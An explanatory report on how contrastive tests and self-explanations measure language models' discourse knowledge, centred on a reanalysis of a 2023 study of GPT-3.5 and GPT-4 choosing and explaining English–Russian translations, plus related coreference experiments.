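# Testing language models for discourse knowledge with contrastive choices and self-explanation

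## Discourse knowledge and how a contrastive test measures it

Discourse knowledge is what a reader needs in order to interpret sentences together, such as who "she" is, which words the writer left out, and why the second sentence follows the first. *Which course?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "discourse" in this sense, to mean language beyond the sentence boundary, when describing a university course on the subject. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce pages of connected text, and researchers want to know how much discourse knowledge they have. One method, the contrastive test, gives a model two or more versions of a text that differ in a single detail and records which one it favours. Only one version fits what came before. *Document-Level Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) asked which translation was correct and also why.

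### The ties between sentences

In the sentences "Robert missed the bus. He walked home.", the words "Robert" and "he" refer to the same person. Linguists call this relation coreference, and they call the earlier expression, "Robert", the antecedent of the pronoun. Sometimes the form of the pronoun is enough to show which antecedent is meant. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "Maryam has a theorem". If the next sentence is "She is exciting", the pronoun refers to Maryam, whereas in "It is exciting" it refers to the theorem.

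Jurafsky and Martin describe the reader as building a mental record of the text, with an entry for each discourse entity, meaning each person or thing the text has introduced. The reader creates an entry at the first mention and looks it up at later ones. The linguist Lauri Karttunen pointed out in 1969 that not every noun phrase creates an entry. A writer can follow "Janet has a car" with "It is a Toyota", but can't do the same after "Janet doesn't have a car", because no car has entered the record. Readers also add entries by inference, so a story that mentions a restaurant can refer to "the chef" without first introducing one.

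Sentences need more than shared entities to be coherent. In their textbook's chapter on coherence, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul. She had to attend a conference." This makes sense because the conference is the reason for the trip. If the second sentence is instead "She likes spinach", the text seems incoherent, though a reader might look for a link, such as a spinach shortage in France. A link such as reason, contrast or evidence is a coherence relation, and a word that marks one, such as "because" or "but", is a connective. Writers often omit the connective, as in "Kevin must be here. His car is parked outside." In the Penn Discourse TreeBank, a collection of English texts annotated with these relations, roughly 18,000 relations have an explicit connective and 16,000 have none.

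Translation errors illustrate three further ties. In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) studied an English–Russian system that translated each sentence in isolation.

- Cohesion is a tie made by wording, such as repeating a name in the same form. The system rendered "Julia" as *Dzhulii* in one sentence and *Yuliya* in the next. Either name is fine, but together they look like two women.
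- Deixis covers words whose reference depends on the situation, such as "I", "you" and "here". Russian has a formal and an informal "you", and a speaker who switches between them halfway through a remark sounds wrong.
- Ellipsis is the omission of words that the context supplies. In "You saw what happened. We all did", the reader fills in "saw". Russian lacks this construction, so the translator has to supply a verb, and the system supplied one that means "wanted".

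Voita and colleagues had annotators judge 2,000 pairs of consecutive translations. In 7% of the pairs, each sentence was good on its own but the two did not work together, so checking the system sentence by sentence would have missed the problem. Deixis, ellipsis and lexical cohesion accounted for about 80% of these cases.

### From the next token to the probability of a text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Generating text means choosing a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

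The same numbers yield a probability for a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, one multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it (the vertical bar reads "given"):

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The result is the string probability, which shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate it for "I want English food" using a model trained on questions about restaurants that predicts each word from only the previous one. The five factors, including one for the end of the sentence, are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and their product is 0.000031. For a page of text, the product would be too small for a computer to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which leaves the ranking of any two texts unchanged.

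Many papers report a token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context, which rises as the probability falls. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) uses base 2, so a token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 and a token with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3.

### Building a contrastive pair

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model connects a pronoun with its antecedent. The tester writes a context C that settles the question: "My grandmother lives alone." A good continuation is "She still cooks." Changing one word gives a bad one, "He still cooks." Both continuations are ordinary English sentences, and only C makes the second one odd, since no man has entered the text. The two versions form a contrastive pair, and the model passes if

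log P(good | C) > log P(bad | C).

Saying that a model "prefers" the good version means only that this inequality holds. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is the probability of a token given C and the tokens before it.

| Token | "She still cooks." | "He still cooks." |
|---|---|---|
| She / He | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| still | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| cooks | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| full stop | 0.20 | 0.20 |
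| Product | 0.0004 | 0.000016 |
| Natural logarithm | −7.82 | −11.04 |

The model gives the good version 25 times the probability of the bad one, so it passes. Most of that difference comes from the pronoun, as it should.

Without the context C, the model might give "She still cooks" a probability of 0.0000002 and "He still cooks" 0.0000003 (these figures are invented too). "He" is then slightly more likely, so C has reversed the order. If the tester had used "She still evaporates" as the bad continuation, the model could have rejected it without using the grandmother, and a pass would not have been evidence of discourse knowledge. For this reason, every wrong translation in Voita and colleagues' test sets is a correct and plausible translation of its own sentence, and only the surrounding sentences expose the error.

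A lopsided pair can also fail a model unfairly. In the invented example, C moved the odds of "She" over "He" from 2 to 3 to 25 to 1, a factor of 37.5. If the model had started out 50 to 1 in favour of "He", the same shift would have left "He" ahead, and the model would have failed despite using the context just as much. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) formalise this problem for grammar. In their account, the probability of a string depends both on how likely anyone is to express that message and on whether the string expresses it according to the rules. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but messages about an unnamed man are far more common than messages about a Cordelia, so a model that scores the second string higher may still have the grammar right. They found a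 real case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. People seldom write about several moons, and GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

Hu and colleagues also defend the use of pairs against critics who hold that a model which knows grammar should separate good sentences from bad by a fixed probability threshold. They argue that messages differ so much in probability that even a model with perfect grammar would show no clean threshold, and tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported their predictions. The argument seems to carry over to discourse, where fit with the context takes the place of grammatical form. Most other influences on probability cancel out within a well-matched pair.

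A tester can fix a lopsided pair by adding a second item with the same two continuations and a context that reverses which one is good. Changing C to "My grandfather lives alone", for example, makes "He still cooks" the good continuation. A model that ignores the context gives each continuation the same score both times, so it gets one item right and the other wrong. Voita and colleagues built their deixis set this way, with a consistently formal and a consistently informal version of every example, so any system that ignores context scores exactly 50% on it.

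Longer continuations are also at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Beyer and colleagues average surprisal over the tokens they compare, and Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, divide a translation's score by its length. Some tests use a contrastive set with several wrong versions, and the right version must outscore them all. With three wrong versions, a random guesser passes a quarter of the time, compared with half when there is only one.

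The same method can test knowledge of coherence relations as well as pronouns. Li and colleagues compare "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because the councilmen feared violence" with a version that ends "because the demonstrators feared violence." They adapted the pair from the Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles that require knowledge of the world to solve. The two sentences are equally grammatical, but only the first gives a sensible reason for the refusal.

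### Ways of getting an answer

The makers of many commercial models do not provide access to string probabilities, but a tester can instead ask the model to judge the continuations. In a forced choice, the prompt shows the context with both continuations and asks which fits better. A model may favour whichever option comes first. (Vamvas and Sennrich also use "forced choice" for ranking probabilities, since the candidates there are fixed in advance too. This report uses it only for prompting, to distinguish the two procedures.) In a yes-or-no test, the prompt shows one continuation at a time and asks whether it fits. A model may answer "yes" every time, which makes it right about every good continuation and wrong about every bad one.

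Both formats rely on metalinguistic prompts, which ask for a judgement about language. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares this kind of prompt with direct measurement on word prediction. The direct measure is the log probability of a sentence's final word given the words before it, summed over the word's tokens if there are several. The metalinguistic measure is the log probability of the same word after a prompt that poses the task as a question, so the model also has to process the question.

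That extra demand can make a model fail even when it has the knowledge being tested. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of the language as well as any other model and still be unable to say which sentences are grammatical. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, conclude that a wrong answer to such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

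The tester can also ask the model to explain why it gave its answer, which is called a self-explanation. A self-explanation is correct if it states the linguistic reason why the answer is right, and faithful if it reports what actually led the model to the answer. Suppose a model picks "She still cooks" and explains that "she" refers back to the grandmother. This explanation is correct. But suppose the tester then reverses the order of the options and the model picks "He still cooks", because it always picks the first option. Then its explanation was unfaithful, since the model had chosen "She still cooks" for its position. If the model had instead written "I chose this option because it came first", the explanation would have been faithful but would have given no linguistic reason for the answer.

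A reader who knows the language can judge whether an explanation is correct from its text alone, but checking whether it is faithful requires a further test, such as reversing the options. Wang and colleagues' raters judged whether explanations were correct, so their ratings don't show whether the explanations were faithful.

### Two meanings of "probe"

Researchers call many of these tests "probes", a word with two senses. A behavioural probe uses only the model's answers or output probabilities. All the procedures described so far are behavioural, including the prompt that Wang and colleagues present under the heading of "probing". The other kind is a probing classifier, which Iyyer (2024), in *Probing / interpretability*, describes as a classifier trained to predict some linguistic property from a model's internal representations, without further training of the model itself. According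 to a guest lecture on interpretability at Stanford (2025), researchers assemble labelled examples, pick a layer and a token position at which to record the model's activations, train a simple classifier (a linear one, for instance) to predict the label from those activations, and measure its accuracy. For the grandmother example, the label might be whether the pronoun's antecedent is a woman.

A known weakness of behavioural probes is that a model can pass them by using a shortcut. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, illustrates this with a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The program classifies "The movie was great" and "I hated it" correctly, but it only looks up words in a short list that labels each one positive or negative, so it would classify "not great" as positive. The two correct answers do not distinguish it from a program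 that takes the whole sentence into account. Contrastive pairs guard against only those shortcuts that the tester has thought of and held constant.

### Origins in grammar and translation

Contrastive testing began with single sentences. Vamvas and Sennrich trace its use on language models to work on grammar by Tal Linzen and colleagues in 2016, and its use on translation systems to Rico Sennrich in 2017. A typical grammatical pair sets "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" against the same sentence with "is", which wrongly agrees with the nearest noun, "cabinet". Sennrich's collection contained 97,000 pairs of German translations covering 13 types of error. In one type, the wrong version drops a negative prefix, so that space probes change speed "expectedly" instead of "unexpectedly". Voita and colleagues then built translation tests in which the correct choice depends on another sentence,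 and Beyer and colleagues adapted SyntaxGym, a toolkit for testing grammar, to build similar tests of coherence in English.

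## The 2023 study that asked models to choose a translation and explain why

In March 2023 Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, used context to keep a translation consistent. They took the test items from the English–Russian sets that Voita and colleagues had built in 2019 for ordinary translation systems. They also asked the models why the chosen translation was the right one, a question that those systems could not have answered.

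### The English–Russian test sets

The sets grew out of the 2,000 pairs of consecutive translations mentioned earlier, which Voita and colleagues had annotators judge in two stages. The annotators first judged each Russian sentence alone and passed it if it was fluent and could translate the English sentence in some context. They then looked only at pairs in which both sentences had passed. To keep personal taste out of the count, they could reject a pair only if no other reading or additional context would have made the sentences fit together. They found that 1,649 pairs were good, 211 contained at least one bad sentence, and 140 (7%) failed only as pairs. Someone checking one sentence at a time would therefore have missed two in five of the faulty pairs.

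Deixis caused 37% of the 140 failures, ellipsis 29% and lexical cohesion 14%. Errors in linking a pronoun to its antecedent made up only 6%. The team built no test set for these errors, noting that other researchers had already studied them at length, so the 2023 study doesn't test whether a model can find a pronoun's antecedent.

There are four sets of test items. Each item has about four consecutive lines of film dialogue, a correct Russian translation, and one or more altered translations.

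- Deixis (3,000 items). The error is a switch between the informal and the formal "you". A program found passages with a consistent form of address and changed the pronouns and verbs to the other form, and people corrected its mistakes. They also threw out passages with words such as "officer" or "honey", which allow only one form. Annotators then read both versions of each passage, and the team removed the 5.5% in which at least one version seemed wrong.
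- Lexical cohesion (2,000 items). The error is a name that appears in two different Russian forms, as "Julia" did in the earlier example. The team used only alternative forms that had a probability of at least 10% in the training data, so that a real system might plausibly produce them.
- Ellipsis affecting inflection (500 items). Russian nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, and if English leaves out the verb, the right ending depends on the missing verb. In "have you been to her home? Her work?", the Russian word for "work" needs the ending that goes with "been to". The altered versions have a wrong ending.
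- Ellipsis of a verb phrase (500 items). The error is a wrong verb in place of the missing one, as in the earlier "We all did" example. The wrong verbs have the right inflection and come from the ten commonest translations of "do".

An error from the annotation shows how a deixis item works. A film character says "We haven't really spoken much since your return" and then asks what is on the other person's mind. The translation system used the formal "you" (*vy*) in the first sentence and the informal "you" in the second. A passage like this yields two items in the test set.

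| Russian for "since your return" | Next sentence, consistent | Next sentence, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| *kak vy vernulis'* ("since you came back", formal) | *Skazhite mne, chto u vas na ume* ("Tell me what's on your mind", formal) | *Skazhi mne, chto u tebya na ume* (the same, informal) |
| *kak ty vernulsya* ("since you came back", informal) | *Skazhi mne, chto u tebya na ume* (informal) | *Skazhite mne, chto u vas na ume* (formal) |

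The mismatch in the top row is an error the system actually made, and the other forms are illustrative. A system that ignores context prefers the same sentence in both rows, so it gets one row right and the other wrong, and scores exactly 50% on this set.

The other sets have no such fixed baseline, partly because some items offer several wrong versions. A context-blind system scored 45.9% on lexical cohesion, 53.0% on inflection and 28.4% on verb-phrase ellipsis. A model's score is evidence that it uses context only if it is higher than these.

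The sets also reveal differences that BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, misses. BLEU counts overlaps in wording between a system's output and a human translation. Voita and colleagues compared the context-blind system with their own system, CADec, which translates each sentence alone and then revises it using the preceding ones. The two systems had almost identical BLEU scores, at 32.40 and 32.38, but CADec got 81.6% of the deixis items right.

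### The prompt

Wang and colleagues showed each GPT model the English passage with all the candidate translations, asked which one was correct, and ended the prompt with "Why?". The models answered in free text, so the researchers extracted the choices with a few rules and checked them by hand.

They scored the translation systems differently, computing the probability of each candidate and counting an item as correct if the right translation had the highest probability. The published comparison therefore mixes two procedures, and the difference could raise or lower the GPT scores. A prompted model sees the candidates side by side, which highlights the one word that varies, whereas a system that scores one candidate at a time lacks this help. But the prompted model also has to interpret a metalinguistic prompt, which makes the task harder. The translation systems had another advantage because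 their developers used 500 deixis items and 500 lexical cohesion items to decide when to stop training, and kept the rest for the final scores.

Wang and colleagues don't report whether they varied the order of the candidates, so a preference for the first option may have distorted the scores. The effect can be large. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) presented every item in both orders. With one of their prompts, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, averaged 80% on French pronouns, but their published measure of order effects implies that it scored about 98% in one order and 62% in the other.

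### How often the models chose correctly

The table compares the GPT models with three translation systems. The GPT figures come from random samples of 100 responses per set. Raters later judged the explanations in these same responses.

| Correct choices (%) | Context-blind system | CADec | DocRepair | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deixis | 50.0 | 81.6 | 91.8 | 58 | 89 |
| Lexical cohesion | 45.9 | 58.1 | 80.6 | 42 | 72 |
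| Ellipsis (inflection) | 53.0 | 72.2 | 86.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Ellipsis (verb phrase) | 28.4 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 74 | 82 |

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Repair for Neural Machine Translation*, introduced DocRepair, which corrects finished Russian translations without using the English source. To train it, they translated each sentence of consistent Russian passages separately into English and back, which introduced inconsistencies. DocRepair learned to recover the original passage from the inconsistent version. Its weakness is verb-phrase ellipsis, probably because round-trip translation seldom turns a Russian verb such as "believed" into a bare "did", so the training data contained few examples of the problem.

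In Wang and colleagues' main results, as in these samples, GPT-3.5 scored below DocRepair on all four sets, and GPT-4 scored below it on all but verb-phrase ellipsis. They concluded that GPT-3.5 was less accurate than conventional translation models. That conclusion is too broad, because GPT-3.5 scored 75% on inflection, slightly above CADec's 72.2%.

GPT-3.5 scored 58% on deixis, which is compatible with guessing because the 95% margin of error for 100 responses is about 10 points either way. On lexical cohesion it scored 42%, lower than the context-blind system. On verb-phrase ellipsis, though, it scored 74%, compared with 28.4% for the context-blind system. GPT-3.5 evidently used the earlier sentences to work out missing verbs, but there is little sign that it used them to keep names and forms of address consistent. This may be because a wrong verb changes the meaning of the passage, while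 an inconsistent form of "you" only sounds wrong.

GPT-4 scored about 30 points higher than GPT-3.5 on both deixis and lexical cohesion. It scored 4 points lower on inflection, well within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the two models, but that can't be true of the inflection sample alone.

The same researchers also had people rate whole-document translations from Chinese into English, and the GPT models did much better there. On a scale from 0 to 5 for discourse quality, which covered consistency and the links between sentences, GPT-4 averaged 3.1, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.8, and Tencent's product, the best of three commercial ones, averaged 2.1. These results don't contradict those of the choice test, which used different languages and included DocRepair. Despite its modest score in the choice test, GPT-3.5 produced connected text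 that people preferred to the commercial output.

### How often the explanations were correct

Raters judged whether the choice and the explanation were each correct in 400 sampled responses per model. The share of correct explanations rose from 18% with GPT-3.5 to 93% with GPT-4 for deixis, from 11% to 86% for lexical cohesion, from 58% to 91% for inflection, and from 75% to 94% for verb-phrase ellipsis. Explanations improved far more than choices did, and on every set GPT-4 explained correctly more often than it chose correctly.

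Wang and colleagues do not state what the raters accepted as a correct explanation, which makes it hard to judge how reliable these ratings are. The detailed scoring guide in their appendix and the agreement they report between annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement) both apply to the ratings of translation quality, not to those of the explanations. The main text describes the raters of the explanations as native speakers without naming the language. The appendix lists two Russian–English evaluators, each with a master's degree in Russian translation and a certificate called Russian Professional Level 8. These qualifications suggest advanced learners of Russian more than native speakers, which could matter for items that depend on whether a form of address sounds natural.

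The choice test's items had been public since 2019, and OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the models' training data, so the models may have seen the correct translations during training. No published answers existed for the explanations, which gave the explanation ratings an advantage over the choice test. Wang and colleagues give this difference as a reason for considering both results together.

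### Matching explanations to choices

The percentages alone don't show whether the correct explanations went with the correct choices. For that, Wang and colleagues report the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose one sorts the responses into four groups:

- a: both choice and explanation are right
- b: only the choice is right
- c: only the explanation is right
- d: neither is right

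Weisstein, in *Phi Coefficient*, gives the formula in terms of these counts:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi is 0 if correct explanations are equally common among right and wrong choices, and 1 if the explanation is right exactly when the choice is right.

Wang and colleagues publish phi and the two percentages for each set, but not the four counts. One can work the counts out, because for 100 responses ad − bc equals 100a − (a + b)(a + c), and the two sums in brackets are the published percentages. For GPT-3.5 on deixis, the percentages are 58 and 18 and phi is 0.293, so

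100a − 58 × 18 = 0.293 × √(58 × 42 × 18 × 82) ≈ 556

and a = 16. The other counts follow by subtraction: b = 58 − 16 = 42, c = 18 − 16 = 2, and d = 40.

The next table applies this calculation to every row. Its counts and last column are reconstructed from the published figures, and the next subsection explains the last column.

| Model and set | Both right | Only choice right | Only explanation right | Neither right | φ | Highest possible φ |
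|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, deixis | 16 | 42 | 2 | 40 | 0.293 | 0.399 |
| GPT-3.5, lexical cohesion | 6 | 36 | 5 | 53 | 0.089 | 0.413 |
| GPT-3.5, inflection | 52 | 23 | 6 | 19 | 0.398 | 0.678 |
| GPT-3.5, verb phrase | 64 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 0.448 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4, deixis | 85 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.279 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4, lexical cohesion | – | – | – | – | 0.293 | 0.647 |
| GPT-4, inflection | 67 | 4 | 24 | 5 | 0.184 | 0.492 |
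| GPT-4, verb phrase | 82 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 0.539 | 0.539 |

In seven of the eight rows, whole-number counts reproduce the published phi to three decimals, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right. The exception is GPT-4's lexical cohesion row, where matching the published phi would require about 66.5 responses with both parts right. A count of 66 would give a phi of 0.262, and 67 would give 0.326. Either a published figure is wrong or the raters judged a number of responses other than 100.

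GPT-3.5's deixis results are the most informative. In the 82 responses without a correct explanation, the model chose correctly 42 times, about as often as it would by guessing. In the 18 responses with a correct explanation, it chose correctly 16 times. These results are what we would expect if GPT-3.5 could solve about a sixth of the items and guessed the rest. A model that knew 16 answers and guessed the other 84 would get 58 right on average, which is GPT-3.5's actual score. With so few responses, such a close match is probably partly luck, but the inflection results are similar. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 90% of the inflection responses with a correct explanation and in 55% of the others, while the context-blind system scored 53.0%. For GPT-3.5, asking "Why?" seems to have separated the items it could solve from the ones it got right by luck, which the choices alone couldn't have done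 for any single item.

Across the three sets with whole-number counts, GPT-4 made 58 wrong choices, and raters accepted the explanation in 44 of those cases. For GPT-3.5, they accepted 19 out of 93. GPT-4 may have known the relevant rule but failed to apply it. For example, a response could state that the Russian noun needs the ending required by the missing verb, then name the candidate with the other ending. Or the raters may have given credit for any true and relevant remark about Russian grammar. Without their criteria, one can't tell which happened. The problem is most serious for inflection, where raters accepted the explanations for 24 of GPT-4's 29 wrong choices.

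### The ceiling on phi

Wang and colleagues concluded that the correlation between choice and explanation did not appear to be significantly better in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. The average phi over the four sets seems to support this, at 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for GPT-4. But the maximum possible phi depends on the two percentages and is not always 1.

In GPT-4's verb-phrase responses, the choice was right in 82 and the explanation in 94. At least 12 correct explanations therefore had to accompany wrong choices, and in the reconstructed counts exactly 12 do. The published phi of 0.539 is the highest value these two totals allow, although it looks like a moderate correlation.

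In general, the number of responses with both parts right can't exceed the smaller of the two totals. *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* derives the resulting limit on phi for fixed totals. If p is the smaller of the two proportions and q the larger, the limit is

φ_max = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

With p = 0.82 and q = 0.94, the upper limit on phi is 0.539. The limit reaches 1 only if p and q are equal, and it falls as they move apart. In the table it ranges from 0.399 to 0.974, so the two models' raw phi values are not directly comparable.

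One remedy is to divide each phi by its maximum possible value. By this measure, the association is stronger for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 on lexical cohesion (45% of the maximum, up from 22%) and verb-phrase ellipsis (100%, up from 46%), but weaker on deixis (36%, down from 73%) and inflection (37%, down from 59%).

Another option is the odds ratio, ad/bc, which compares the odds of a right choice with and without a correct explanation and has no upper limit. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it goes from 7.6 to 8.0 on deixis and falls from 7.2 to 3.5 on inflection. On verb-phrase ellipsis it rises from 8.7 to infinity, because GPT-4 never chose correctly without also explaining correctly. The adjustment matters on deixis, where dividing phi by its limit made the link look half as strong, while the odds ratio barely changes.

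Small counts make all these measures unstable. Only three of GPT-4's deixis responses had both the choice and the explanation wrong. If the total numbers of correct choices and correct explanations stayed the same, one more response with both right would raise phi from 0.279 to 0.405, and one fewer would lower it to 0.154.

The conclusion therefore holds for the four sets taken together, but not for verb-phrase ellipsis. It also obscures a difference between the models. Across the three sets with whole-number counts for both models, GPT-3.5 gave a correct explanation for 64% of its right choices and GPT-4 for 97%. But a correct explanation came with a right choice 87% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% of the time for GPT-4, so a correct explanation from GPT-4 was no more reason to trust its choice, even though GPT-4 chose better overall.

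### The effect of training

Wang and colleagues also tried to find out which kinds of training improve a model's handling of discourse. They had a series of OpenAI models translate Chinese web fiction into English. They scored the translations with d-BLEU, a version of BLEU that compares whole documents, and had people rate general quality and discourse quality from 0 to 5.

| Model | Training | d-BLEU | General quality | Discourse quality |
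|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Predicting web text | 3.3 | – | – |
| InstructGPT (SFT) | GPT-3 plus examples written by people | 7.1 | – | – |
| InstructGPT (FeedME-1) | As above, plus model outputs that people rated highly | 14.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| InstructGPT (FeedME-2) | Similar examples, but starting from Codex, a model trained on program code | 16.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| InstructGPT (PPO) | FeedME-2 plus reinforcement learning from human feedback | 17.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
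| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | Further training for dialogue | 17.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 | No detailed account available | 18.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model trains to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. The version with this training scored 0.4 points higher in discourse quality than the one without it. The version whose training started with program code scored 2 points higher than FeedME-1 in d-BLEU but 0.2 points lower in discourse quality. Wang and colleagues took the results as evidence that supervised examples and human feedback both help with translating documents.

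They also acknowledge that this isn't a strict comparison, because OpenAI changed other things between versions. Differences of 0.2 on a five-point scale are also small, and no model reached an average of 3, which the scoring guide describes as "ok". Their suggestion that GPT-4 made better choices because of supervised data and human feedback is uncertain too, since they had no detailed account of how OpenAI trained it.

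In the table, GPT-4's large gains over GPT-3.5 in choosing and explaining translations did not go with better connected text. Averaged over the four English–Russian sets, GPT-4 scored 78.5% on choices and 91% on explanations, compared with about 62% and 40.5% for GPT-3.5. Yet raters scored its fiction translations slightly lower for discourse quality, at 2.8 against 2.9. The languages and the kind of text differ, so the lower score may be due to the Chinese fiction rather than to GPT-4's discourse knowledge.

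### Later models

All these scores are for two models as OpenAI offered them in March 2023, and they don't measure what current systems can do. No one appears to have published a replication of the full procedure, with the same test sets and human ratings of the explanations, on a model from 2025 or 2026.

The closest later work covers parts of the 2023 study. Ataee and colleagues made 12 models choose between translations, but from English into French. They gave each model four versions of the prompt, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning before the choice. A poster from HSE, a university in Moscow, presents a Russian test that includes coreference, discourse relations and ellipsis, and lists GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Scout among the four models tested. Researchers also still use the older, probability-based form of the test. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution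 in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) applies it to the translation of English pronouns into German and French.

Repeating the study today would require new test items. The English–Russian sets have been online since 2019, and Wang and colleagues also released their data and annotations, so a newer model may have been trained on both the correct translations and explanations of them, along with judgments of those explanations.

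## Controlled tests of coreference and discourse entities

The 2023 study did not test the link between a pronoun and its antecedent. Other researchers have tested it within one language, usually English. They change a single verb, quantifier or intervening sentence and record how a model's probabilities shift. Most of these tests need token probabilities, so the researchers used older or smaller models. Newer systems have superseded every model in this section, including those in the two 2026 studies.

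### Verb meaning and the next person mentioned

English speakers expect to hear more about John after "John aggravated Mary", because they want to know what was so aggravating, and more about Mary after "John praised Mary", because they want to know what she did to deserve it. Linguists call an expectation about who will be mentioned next a next-mention bias, and this effect of verbs implicit causality. In *Predicting Reference*, Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020) tested for this effect in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, two language models from 2019.

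The researchers compared the probabilities of "He" and "She" as the next word after contexts such as "John aggravated Mary." Each item named a man and a woman, so the pronoun showed which of them the model predicted would be mentioned next. The researchers combined 20 verbs of each kind with 24 pairs of people and swapped the roles to cancel out any general preference for "he". In two further versions, the context ended in "because" or "and as a result" instead of a full stop. Unlike Winograd schemas, the items have no single right answer, so the standard for comparison is how strongly people prefer one person over the other.

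| Probability share of the subject ("John") | GPT-2, "aggravated" type | GPT-2, "praised" type | Transformer-XL, "aggravated" type | Transformer-XL, "praised" type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| "because" | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| "and as a result" | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

In an earlier experiment, people who continued sentences with verbs like "aggravated" mentioned the subject next 60% of the time after a full stop and 85% of the time after "because". The models should at least have favoured the subject more for verbs like "aggravated" than for verbs like "praised". After a full stop, Transformer-XL did not distinguish between the two types, and GPT-2 tended to favour the subject more for verbs like "praised".

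Upadhye and colleagues concluded that the models' predictions mostly did not resemble people's, and they saw no compelling evidence of sensitivity to the verb. The "because" row suggests a milder conclusion, since both models favoured the subject more for "aggravated" than for "praised" there, by 21 points in GPT-2 and 16 in Transformer-XL (95% margins of 5 points or less). The models had apparently learned something about whom each verb implies is responsible, but it affected their predictions only when the context ended in a causal connective, whereas people expect a cause even without one.

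Two other contrasts had weak effects on GPT-2. People mention the subject next 84% of the time after "The man jogged to the woman" and 51% of the time after "The man handed a gift to the woman", because the recipient of a gift is likely to do something with it. GPT-2's figures were 63% and 54%. Changing "handed" to "was handing" raises the human figure from 57% to 80%, but raised GPT-2's only from 54% to 62%. All the human figures come from earlier experiments with similar but not identical sentences.

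### Noun phrases that introduce no entity

In *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, Schuster and Linzen (2022) turned Karttunen's observation about Janet's car into a test. They ran it on four sizes of GPT-2 and on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020. In one item, "and it was the best thing at the picnic" follows either "Michael baked a cake" or "Michael didn't bake a cake". The continuation should be more probable after the first context, because a cake exists only in that one.

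Comparing the two probabilities directly can mislead. One context might make some unrelated continuation so likely that little probability remains for anything else. Schuster and Linzen therefore added a neutral continuation N, "and it's not a big deal", which fits both contexts. They then calculated how large a share the referring continuation R takes of the two:

P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))

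A model passes if this share is larger after "baked" than after "didn't bake". All five models passed on nearly every item, both with this negation and with "managed to bake" against "failed to bake". They did equally well with "wants to bake". They scored at about chance with "I know that Michael baked a cake" against "I doubt that Michael baked a cake".

The models' failure on "doubt" is weak evidence that they lack discourse knowledge, because people's judgements did not match the theory either. Many participants accepted "It is very noisy at night" after "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", apparently reading the noise as the reason for the doubt. Without ten human judgements per context, the researchers could have mistaken a flaw in the items for a gap in the models' knowledge.

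The models may have scored well on negation only because they had learned that negated clauses often come before an "it" that refers to nothing in particular, as in "it's not a big deal". A second experiment prevented this shortcut by putting an affirmative and a negated clause in the same context, such as "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." The good continuation is "The shirt is blue" and the bad one is "The hat is blue". Schuster and Linzen made four versions of each context by swapping the nouns and the order of the clauses. They counted a model as systematic on an item only if it got all four right, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening by random guessing.

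People chose as predicted on almost all of these items. GPT-3 did best among the models, but it was systematic on only slightly more than half of the negation items. The smallest GPT-2 picked the same continuation in all four versions, regardless of context, 52% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3.

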